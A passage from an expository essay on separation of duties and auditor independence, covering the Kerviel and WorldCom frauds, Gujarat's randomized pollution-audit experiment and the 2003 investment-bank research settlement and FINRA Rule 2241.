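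Suppose the council's buyer and the chair supplier stand to gain £900 if the storekeeper signs for six chairs that never arrived. If they could bribe him safely, they would pay up to £900, so the council would have to offer him £900 to report them, all that his report would save. But bribes are usually worth less to the storekeeper than their face value, because he has to hide the money and trust people he knows to be dishonest. If he values each pound of a bribe at 30p, a reward of £270 is enough. In general, the reward must be at least k × G, where G is the conspirators' gain and k is the value to the checker of each pound they offer, so separation of duties is cheap to maintain when k is low. The reward also has to depend on proof, or the storekeeper could earn it by inventing faults.

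Making collusion more expensive doesn't always reduce theft. *Effect of separation of duties on firm costs and employee incentives* (Jones, 1996) models a fraud in which one employee bears the whole cost of recruiting the others. As that cost rises, the employee must steal more for the fraud to be worthwhile. If recruiting the storekeeper costs the buyer the equivalent of £500, a £300 theft is no longer worthwhile but a £900 theft still is. Separation of duties may stop small thefts but give anyone who still goes ahead a reason to steal more.

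Jones also finds, less intuitively, that collusion becomes more likely as its cost rises, and that separating duties more often than not fails to pay for itself if the firm has to hire extra people. These results come from a model that makes assumptions about what tempts employees, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. A firm that can divide the work among its existing staff avoids much of the expense.

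In surveys of fraud, losses tend to be larger when people collude. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the largest regular survey. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000 and the total was over $3.4 billion, according to the accounting firm Dean Dorton's summary, *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations* (2026). The average loss was therefore about $1.4 million, so a few very large frauds must account for much of the money. In the 2022 edition, more than half the cases involved at least two people. The median loss in that edition was $57,000 for one person acting alone, $145,000 for two people and $219,000 for three or more.

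These figures can't show how common collusion is among frauds in general. For the 2024 edition, the association asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated in a recent period, and accepted only completed investigations that had identified the culprits with reasonable certainty. Asking for the largest case favours big schemes, which may need more people, but the survey also misses conspirators who successfully conceal their fraud. The higher losses fit Jones's prediction that colluders steal more, but they would also appear if large frauds took more people to carry out.

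### Société Générale and the trader who knew the checks

Separation of duties can also fail without collusion, if the person being checked knows enough about the checks. Traders at Société Générale, a large French bank, did not run the back office, but in January 2008 the bank discovered that one of them, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up unauthorised positions of about €50 billion. It lost €4.9 billion, several times as much as Barings lost.

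Kerviel had worked in the middle office, which monitors traders' positions and risks, before he became a trader in 2005. The bank's explanatory note of January 2008 describes how he used that experience. He entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset his real bets, choosing types that required no cash payments or immediate confirmation from the other side. He then cancelled or replaced them before the checks that would have exposed them.

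Kerviel's knowledge was only part of the explanation. The bank's own inspectors later found more than 70 alerts related to his trading, and control staff had often followed their procedures correctly but accepted his answers without pursuing them. Kerviel has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. A French court convicted him in 2010, and in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

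A much smaller case at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, also lasted longer than it should have, for similar reasons. O'Connor's *Flawed oversight let trader mask losses with fake transactions* reports that a trader recorded 426 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022. Compliance Monitor's *Junior trader hid losses in 420 fake trades to avoid disappointing supervisors* says that the trader got past four internal control systems, and that the bank could have prevented the trades or spotted them sooner if it had acted effectively on earlier reviews. Unwinding the trades cost $57.8 million, and the regulator fined the bank £13 million.

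Traders need to know the rules they must follow, including that the bank may confirm any trade with the counterparty, but not which trades it will pick or when. Suppose a bank picks 1% of trades at random and contacts the counterparty before a trader has time to cancel them. The chance that none of 426 fictitious trades is selected is 0.99 to the power of 426, or about 1.4%. Even a trader who knew the full method couldn't plan around it. But the check would accomplish little if staff accepted the trader's explanation for a missing counterparty.

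Keeping controls secret makes them hard to improve, because traders often know where a procedure is unreliable but can't point out flaws in a check they have never heard of. The controls may not stay secret either, since Leeson and Kerviel both learned how the checks worked by doing ordinary jobs in the departments that ran them.

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A bank can follow the same principle by letting staff discuss and criticise its methods while hiding only the random selection. Some checks depend on a fixed threshold or timetable, which the bank can change when someone who has run those checks moves to a trading desk. The bank can also have a separate team plant fictitious trades to see whether the control staff catch them.

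## WorldCom, 2002: internal auditors under the finance chief they audited

Barings' internal auditors found the weakness that ruined the bank, and managers ignored them. At WorldCom, a telecoms company based in Clinton, Mississippi, the internal auditors worked for the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was directing the fraud. It ran for about three years before they found it. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, describe in detail how the auditors found it. The three joined WorldCom's board after the scandal broke. They could not interview Sullivan, the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, or anyone from the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, so they are surer of what the records contained than of who knew about it.

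### Running costs recorded as assets

WorldCom's largest expense was *line costs*, the cost of carrying calls and data, much of it paid to other companies for using their networks. A company has to deduct a running cost like this from its profit straight away, but when it buys a cable, it records an asset and deducts the price gradually over the cable's life. If a company spent $800 million on line costs in one quarter but recorded them as a cable that would last 20 years, that quarter's profit would fall by $10 million instead of $800 million.

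In 1999 and 2000, Sullivan's staff cut reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, mostly by drawing down reserves the company had set aside for expected bills. When the large reserves ran out, they moved line costs into asset accounts under the label "prepaid capacity". The aim was to keep reported line costs at about 42% of revenue, when the true figure was typically above 50%.

On 25 June 2002, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly transferred $3.852 billion in this way. It later found another $3.831 billion of misreported earnings, and Beresford and colleagues counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. EBSCO's *WorldCom scandal* gives the final total as about $11 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the first announcement. A Harvard case study by Kaplan and Kiron (2005) puts the job losses at 17,000.

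### Whom the auditors answered to

By March 1999, WorldCom's organisation chart showed the internal auditors reporting both to an executive and to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. Most of the committee's members believed the department answered to them, but Thornburgh (2003), in *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, concluded that it did not. Cynthia Cooper, who headed the department, reported to Sullivan from February 2000. He and Ebbers decided its budget, staffing, pay and bonuses, and Sullivan seems to have sometimes decided whether she could address the committee.

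They also influenced how the auditors spent their time. In autumn 2000, Ebbers assigned them a monthly report on customer orders, which had no audit purpose and took most of the staff's time for at least six months. The department scheduled an audit of line costs every year, but that audit was always the first to be postponed. The audit committee approved each year's plan but heard about changes only afterwards, if at all.

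The reporting line also kept information from the auditors. Many accounting employees knew or suspected that the entries were wrong, but apparently none of them told internal audit before April 2002. Some had seen on the company's website that the department reported to Sullivan. They may have been right to be wary, since Sullivan, when he was considering dismissing some employees, once had an auditor obtain their contracts by pretending to need them for an audit.

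### The ledger and the footnote

The department's charter entitled it to "full, free and unrestricted access" to company records, but few of the auditors had full access to the general ledger, the master record of the company's transactions, and the company later restricted even that. Andersen repeatedly asked to see the computerised ledger, and WorldCom staff refused each time. Andersen should have told the audit committee, but there is no evidence that it did.

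The two groups of auditors did little to cover each other's gaps. Cooper's department focused on saving money and improving operations, and assumed that Andersen was following transactions through to the ledger. One employee told the investigators that the department was wary of digging in Sullivan's "backyard". Andersen did not rely on the internal auditors' work.

The internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001, when they reviewed capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets. Sullivan told the controller, David Myers, that he did not want a comprehensive audit. That December, the accounting staff sent over a chart attributing $2.3 billion of the year's capital spending, about a third of the company's total, to "Corporate". The group that ran the network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, asked what the corporate projects were, but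 the investigators could not establish what answer he got. In the final audit report, the corporate figure was $174 million, and a footnote explained that it excluded line costs, among other items. The footnote was a clue because line costs did not belong in a table of capital spending.

### Four weeks in 2002

Ebbers resigned in April 2002, and KPMG replaced Andersen as outside auditor around the same time. In late May, Cooper brought forward a follow-up to the capital spending audit and extended it to the accounting. Her reasons are unclear. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had sent the company an inquiry in March, and Sullivan had recently screamed at her over another audit.

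On 29 May, a finance employee told the auditors that "prepaid capacity" accounted for some of the differences between reports, at roughly $800 million a quarter. They had apparently never heard the term. Myers emailed Cooper questioning whether the audit was worth doing. About a week later, Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up" first. If she had agreed, the audit would have missed all the transfers made in 2001 and early 2002.

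Gene Morse, another audit manager, gained access to the computerised journal entries, reportedly with help from the information technology staff. He quickly found the first improper entry because the amounts were huge and round. Tracing the rest was harder. The auditors combed through hundreds of thousands of entries, often at night so their bosses wouldn't notice, and crashed the company's computers, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal story by IRE, a journalists' association. CFO magazine quotes Cooper describing how sums moved up to three times before ending up in small amounts across many assets.

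According to WorldCom's statement to the SEC, Cooper and Smith contacted Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, on or about 12 June. Bobbitt and KPMG's lead partner, Farrell Malone, encouraged Cooper to continue. Five days later, Cooper and Smith asked an accountant to explain the entries. The accountant referred them to her manager, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

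Sullivan then asked Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week to tell the full committee, while he looked for other costs that could offset the error. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day, 20 June. Sullivan argued that the disputed costs would produce revenue later and so belonged in later years. Some directors who were not accountants found this reasonable, so Malone's opinion was important, and he had no earlier approval of the accounts to defend. The committee gave Sullivan the weekend to make his case in writing. On 24 June, KPMG rejected the argument and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The company fired Sullivan, Myers resigned, and the public announcement came the next day, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity.

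### Why this was not blinding

In 2001, WorldCom's auditors were in nearly the opposite position to a blinded checker. The accounting staff gave them an explanation, and even wording for their report, but most of the auditors could not open the ledger to test the explanation. The people under review had chosen this restriction, and it covered the records that would have exposed them.

Another employee's experience supports the view that access was the main obstacle to finding the entries. Robert Pierson, a director in the operations division, got full access to the accounting system in May 2002 for an unrelated project. Within minutes, he found large, round credits to line costs that "jumped off the page". But he didn't know that the accounting was improper, because nobody had explained prepaid capacity to him.

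Access to the ledger was therefore not enough by itself. The accountants who made the entries had seen them every quarter, but most were too afraid of losing their jobs to expose them. The internal auditors had a $2.3 billion clue in December 2001 and accepted an explanation for it. By the following June, Ebbers had left and a new outside auditor with no stake in the old accounts had arrived, among other changes, so it is hard to say how much the internal auditors' later success was due to their access to the ledger.

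### The present rules for internal auditors

The IIA's current standards, in force since 9 January 2025, make the board responsible for most of what WorldCom's audit committee left to Sullivan. In the standards, "board" can mean an audit committee.

The IIA expects the board to give the internal audit department a mandate, which sets out its authority, role and responsibilities, and to approve a charter that records it. The board should also work with senior managers to give the auditors unrestricted access to records and people, and ask whether anyone is limiting that access. WorldCom's charter promised such access. Thornburgh could not tell whether Cooper had ever complained about the restrictions, so requiring the board to ask about them may be more useful than promising access in a charter.

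The *chief audit executive*, who heads the department, has two reporting lines. She answers to the board for the audit work, and the board authorises her appointment and removal and approves her budget. For everyday administration she usually reports to a manager, preferably the chief executive. According to the IIA, her independence may be impaired if she reports to the finance chief and audits a department that also reports to him. The board should meet her at least once a year without managers present. WorldCom's minutes record no private meeting with Cooper between 1999 and March 2002.

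Some chief audit executives also run another function, such as compliance. If the arrangement is permanent, the audit charter must describe the extra role and its safeguards, and someone else must audit that function, such as an outside firm that reports to the board. If it is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance while the executive holds the role and for 12 months afterwards. Individual auditors must wait 12 months before auditing a department they used to work in. They may give advice on it sooner, but they must disclose the connection before accepting the work.

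An auditor who discovers any other threat to her objectivity tells the chief audit executive, who can reassign her, postpone the audit, change its scope or bring in an outsider. If the problem emerges after the audit, the chief audit executive must discuss it with the people affected by the findings. The chief audit executive also reports any impairment of their own objectivity to the board, and confirms to it at least once a year that the department is independent.

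A board can depart from many of these arrangements. If the board and the chief audit executive agree that one of the conditions is unnecessary, she records the reasons and what will replace it. If she disagrees, she can conclude that the department doesn't conform to the standards and document why for an outside assessor. This safeguard relies heavily on one employee having the courage to disagree with the board.

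### The Three Lines Model

The IIA's Three Lines Model, a 2020 revision of its older "three lines of defence", describes where internal audit fits among an organisation's other checks. The first line is the managers and staff who provide the product or service and handle its risks. The second is specialists, such as compliance officers and risk managers, who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. Both lines belong to management, and a small organisation may combine them. The third line, internal audit, reports to the governing body and stays out of management decisions so that it can assess the other two. Outside auditors and regulators add further checks.

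The three lines model is useful for assigning responsibilities, but its numbering can make the lines look like three independent filters. If each line missed 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% would get past all three. If all three relied on the same finance chief's word, up to 20% could get through. At WorldCom, the accounting staff took orders from Sullivan, the company's lawyers were scattered and had little influence, and Sullivan controlled the internal auditors' pay. An organisation that wants to know how many independent lines it has could ask how many would still work if a given executive were dishonest.

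### Evidence on audit departments and honest accounts

*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) scored American companies' internal audit departments on six features, including the staff's experience and whether the department reported to the audit committee. Companies with higher scores showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings, such as unusual accounting adjustments. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found that management misconduct was less likely at companies with better internal audit departments, after allowing for the quality of the board and the outside auditor.

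Both studies are correlational, and a company whose managers want honest accounts may also be more willing to pay for good auditors. The measure of independence is crude. WorldCom's chart showed a reporting line to the audit committee, so a survey limited to reporting lines might have rated its internal auditors as independent. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed the chief auditors of about 190 large American companies and found that competence and independence each did more for the quality of financial reports when the other was present. This fits WorldCom, where Thornburgh thought the auditors were diligent and well qualified.

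Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where people spend a few years before moving into management. An auditor in this position may be reluctant to criticise a manager who could soon be her boss. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found that outside auditors charged such companies higher fees. They also ran an experiment in which outside auditors rated internal auditors from these departments as less objective than others, but no less competent. Both results reflect outside auditors' perceptions, but Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found that companies that rotated staff through internal audit also had lower-quality financial reports. Managers who have worked as auditors may run their own departments better, a benefit that these comparisons could easily miss.

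### The auditor is still an employee

Critics of internal audit object that its staff remain employees whatever the reporting line. Even under the current standards, the board only gives "input" on the chief audit executive's pay and appraisal. Budgets are another source of pressure. In May 2002, Cooper showed the audit committee that WorldCom had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, while peer telecoms companies had one for every 1,639. WorldCom spent $87,000 a year on each auditor, and its peers spent $161,000. Sullivan had told the committee that Ebbers wanted to halve Cooper's budget and had been talked out of it. For years, the department had tried to win acceptance by finding savings, which may help to explain why it examined the accounts so little.

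The board may not be independent either. Members of WorldCom's audit committee typically joined it at Ebbers' request, and the committee met for only three to five hours a year. Reporting directly to such a committee offers limited protection until its members are willing to challenge management, as Bobbitt was in June 2002.

The usual reply is that employees know the company and are there all year, so they can notice things outsiders miss. WorldCom partly supports this. Andersen's outside auditors accepted management's explanations and missed the fraud, while Cooper's internal team exposed it within weeks of looking at the accounting. But false entries had been going into the books since 1999, and her team had been there the whole time.

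Hiring outside auditors does not remove the problem if the company under audit still chooses and pays them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors show. AI companies face the same difficulty when they set up their own audit functions. For auditors on the staff, a board could go further than the standards require and set the chief audit executive's pay itself. The board would then need to know enough about her work to judge it without relying on the finance chief's opinion.

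## Gujarat's pollution auditors: an experiment in who appoints and pays

WorldCom's outside auditor was a separate company, but WorldCom chose it and paid it. Most outside auditing works this way, and the question of who should pay also arises for outside evaluators of AI models. In 2009, four economists began testing an alternative with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Industrial plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and a second team re-measured some of the auditors' work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and the plants polluted less.

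### The old system

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the category studied hired a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

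Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Manufacturers asked a court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the board never used the reports. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court kept the scheme in 2010 and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use".

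The board did punish polluters when it had evidence it trusted. In the year before the experiment, it had power or water cut off at least once at about one in ten of the plants.

### Four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the reformed system, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept the one assigned. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never audited this category of plant, repeated a random 20% of the readings. These *backchecks* were done at the same spots in the plant, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.

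In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on the average gap between his readings and the backcheck readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the honesty of the two groups.

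### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
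| Backcheck particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |

Readings can bunch just below a limit without anyone lying, because plants might spend just enough on filters to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, though, the backchecks would have bunched there too, and they did not. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found, perhaps because inventing a figure just below the limit is cheaper than properly documenting a clean chimney.

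Some of the 29% may have been honest readings. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the backchecks were unannounced. But this was true in both groups, so it can't easily explain why the reform made such a difference.

The same firms reported differently under the reformed system, so the effect did not come only from attracting more honest firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems over the two years and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the reformed system. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, but the rates were similar in both groups, and correcting for the missing reports changed the results little.

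### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

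The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties may explain this. Closure warnings and disconnections made up fewer than 10% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Accurate audit reports therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to clean up.

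The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does, and they omit some of what plants spent on reducing it.

### Why the experiment cannot separate the changes

Every plant under the reformed system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the changes separately. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

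They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A higher fee without backchecks would let auditors pocket the extra money or share it with the plant.

There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Under the reformed system, reported pollution declined during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues think the pay made reports more accurate. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how the scoring worked, using the auditors' own first-year readings, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning how closely they were being measured.

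The evidence on backchecks is weaker. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they had recently had a surprise backcheck at one of them, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Firms working under both systems could have spent the extra income from the higher fee on better audits everywhere, but they didn't. The fee may still have given them more to lose if the board struck them off, although the cost of proper measurement used up most or all of the increase. The experiment provides no separate evidence on random assignment.

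### What the auditor and the plant did not know

The reform hid from auditors which of their readings the colleges would repeat, much as a bank can hide which trades it will confirm, but it hid nothing about the plants themselves. If each visit had a 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invented his figures on ten visits would have about an 11% chance of avoiding a backcheck altogether. If he knew in advance which two visits the colleges would repeat, he could measure honestly on those and invent the other eight.

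Emissions vary from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading may not match a backcheck ten days later, and a single mismatch proves little. But this variation should make some readings too high and others too low, so it is much harder to excuse an auditor whose readings are nearly always too low.

An auditor must not learn of a backcheck until he has submitted his readings. In Gujarat, the year's report was not due until the following February, so a plant may have had time to tell its auditor about one. Requiring auditors to submit their readings within a day of each visit would close this gap.

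Plants did not know which auditor they would get, so they could not agree on a result beforehand. A plant could still offer a bribe once the auditor arrived, but backchecks raised the price by making a false report riskier. The system then depends on the people doing the backchecks, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily miss.

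### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor who invents a reading knows that he is lying, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore made a similar case in their 2002 article, "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits". In CFO's summary, companies should worry less about crooked accountants than about unconscious bias in well-meaning ones.

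Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 139 auditors from the largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. *Paper's findings not new to profession*, in Accounting Today, gives the same numbers of auditors and cases for the 2002 article, so the two publications probably describe the same experiment.

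The difference is modest, but nobody's fee or job was at stake. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

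Some agents received a fixed fee, so they gained nothing from a good deal for their client, but the type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. A third experiment, in which every agent had a fixed fee, produced a similar gap, even when agents never met their clients. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have stuck to their public advice to appear consistent, but working auditors would have the same motive.

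These results suggest that a flat fee and random assignment may not be enough, since the agents hadn't chosen their clients either and still sided with them. Who an auditor thinks he is working for may matter more, and paying auditors from a central pool could help by making the regulator the client.

The laboratory results may differ from Gujarat's, where better incentives made auditors much more accurate, because the inaccurate reporting in Gujarat seems to have been mostly deliberate. An auditor who skipped a measurement can take it next time if honesty pays better, but one who sincerely overvalues a company doesn't know what to correct. A chimney reading also leaves less room for judgement than a company valuation. Paying auditors for accuracy is therefore likely to work better for measurements than for opinions, especially where nobody can later establish the right answer.

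### Reputation and lawsuits

None of the laboratory participants faced punishment for fraud, which Moore and colleagues regard as perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real auditors. Some accounting researchers argue that lawsuits and other outside accountability give auditors enough reason to be honest. Moore and colleagues reply that the pressure to please a client is immediate, while punishment is distant and uncertain. A threat also does little to correct a bias that the auditor hasn't noticed. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC to eliminate the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

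That seems to underrate sanctions, at least for deliberate fraud. Gujarat's auditors had long faced the threat of losing their certification, but it meant little while nobody was repeating their measurements. Backchecks made the threat more believable.

Reputation had some effect even under the old system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms whose clients had chosen them. The firms ranged from unbiased to understating pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. More accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired trustworthy auditors to show the board they had little to hide.

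With only 17 firms, the estimates are imprecise, and the link between accuracy and audit fees could be chance. Even if the explanation is right, reputation doesn't solve the regulator's problem, because clean plants pay for auditors known for accuracy while dirty plants look for auditors known for leniency. Both kinds of auditor find clients, and the regulator learns least about the dirty plants, which it most needs to know about.

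### Rotation and assignment

Another common proposal is *rotation*, which forces a company to change auditors every few years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the accounting scandals, but Congress did not adopt it.

A new auditor has no earlier approval to defend, which helped when KPMG replaced Andersen at WorldCom. But Gujarat already rotated auditors through its three-year limit, and false reports were still common. A plant that had to replace its auditor could choose another lenient one, and the old auditor could look for work at a different plant. Rotation limits how long a company keeps an auditor, but the company still chooses the next one unless an outsider assigns it.

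Changing auditors also has a drawback, because a new auditor has to learn the client's business. This matters little for someone sampling waste water but a great deal for someone auditing a multinational's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year. However, a longer term would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

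Gujarat has since adopted random assignment across the state. The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, and the revised version of January 2015 cites the experiment, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software the board introduced that March. Plants pay a fixed price, and the software picks their auditors at random. Neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose which auditor a plant gets, so a plant can't get a lenient one by bribing an official.

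## Investment banks after 2003: barriers between advisers, analysts and traders

Gujarat could take the choice of auditor away from the plants because the auditors worked for separate firms. A large investment bank has a similar conflict within a single firm. Its bankers earn fees by advising companies on takeovers and helping them sell shares. Its research analysts publish reports telling investors whether to buy those companies' shares, and its traders buy and sell the same shares. The bankers can lose a client over a critical report, and they know secrets that the traders could profit from. Banks rely on information barriers for both problems, but in the late 1990s the barriers did little to protect the analysts.

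### Ratings the analysts did not believe

In April 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released internal emails from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, several of them from Henry Blodget, its former star internet analyst. On the day Merrill began covering the search company GoTo.com, a client asked Blodget what was interesting about it apart from banking fees. He replied "nothin", according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget*. Spitzer also alleged that Merrill had sent GoTo drafts of its research for approval. Blodget called shares in another company, InfoSpace, a "powder keg", yet CNN/Money (2002) reported that Merrill never advised selling them as the price fell from $261 to $13.50.

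Spitzer chose the most damaging emails, so they can't show how often this happened. They do show that the analysts had their own opinions of the shares, so their problem was loyalty. Time's *Eliot Spitzer* describes an email in which Blodget threatened to have his team start rating stocks as it saw them, whatever the effect on other business. Another senior analyst wrote that the idea of independence from the bankers was "a big lie", according to InternetNews' *New York AG Hits Merrill on ‘Tainted’ Advice*.

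### What the settlement required

State and federal regulators then investigated the rest of the industry. They alleged that bankers had improperly influenced research at ten firms, and that three of the ten, including Merrill, had published fraudulent reports. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations but agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million. A federal judge approved the settlement in October 2003, and two more firms joined in 2004.

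The settlement separated research analysts from investment bankers. Senior managers had to set the research budget without input from bankers. Bankers also lost any say in analysts' appraisals and pay, and in which companies analysts covered. Analysts could no longer help to win banking business or to market a share sale. The two departments had to work in separate places and could talk directly only in circumstances the settlement listed, often with a lawyer or compliance officer present.

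The detailed terms in the SEC's *Addendum A* still allowed the heads of research and banking to report to the same person, provided that person had no direct responsibility for banking. Such a manager has no deals of her own to protect, but she may still care about the bank's total profit, and bankers contribute to that more visibly than analysts do.

For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms, and an outside consultant made the final decision on what to buy. The banks set aside $432.5 million for this research, nearly a third of the settlement's total. The arrangement resembles Gujarat's central pool, since each bank paid for the research but did not control who provided it.

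### What is still in force in 2026

The settlement's special restrictions no longer apply. The court had already relaxed some of them in 2010, and on 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the rest, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA's own rule on research, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, has applied since 2015.

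| | 2003 settlement | FINRA Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 12 | The surviving settlement firms and over 250 others |
| Research budget | Set by senior managers without bankers' input | Set by senior managers who do no banking work |
| Analysts' pay | No link to banking revenue | No link to particular deals or to help given to bankers |
| Keeping the departments apart | Physical separation | Information barriers or other safeguards |
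| Talking to bankers | Barred with listed exceptions, often chaperoned | Allowed if the firm manages the conflict |

The rule is looser than the settlement on pay. It requires a report to disclose whether the analyst's pay depended partly on the firm's overall banking revenue, which implies that such pay is allowed. The rule is strict in other respects. Bankers may not review a report before publication, and the company it covers may see a draft only to check facts. Nobody at the firm may retaliate against an analyst for an unfavourable report. A committee without bankers approves each lead analyst's pay every year, and must consider how well the analyst's recommendations matched the shares' later performance. Like the accuracy pay in Gujarat, this gives analysts a reason to be right, although a share price is a much noisier measure of accuracy than a second chimney reading.

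Firms must also publish the percentage of their ratings that are "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage of companies in each group that were recent banking clients. If clients make up 60% of the "buy" ratings and 5% of the "sell" ratings, a reader has reason to be suspicious, though the bank may simply win more business from healthy companies.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to ending the chaperoning. One of his examples was an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly helped it compete for a share sale in 2014. Cook replies that analysts at several settlement firms broke the same rules over the same sale, so the settlement hadn't stopped them. This is a fair answer to the example but doesn't show that chaperoning was useless, because nobody can count the conversations it prevented.

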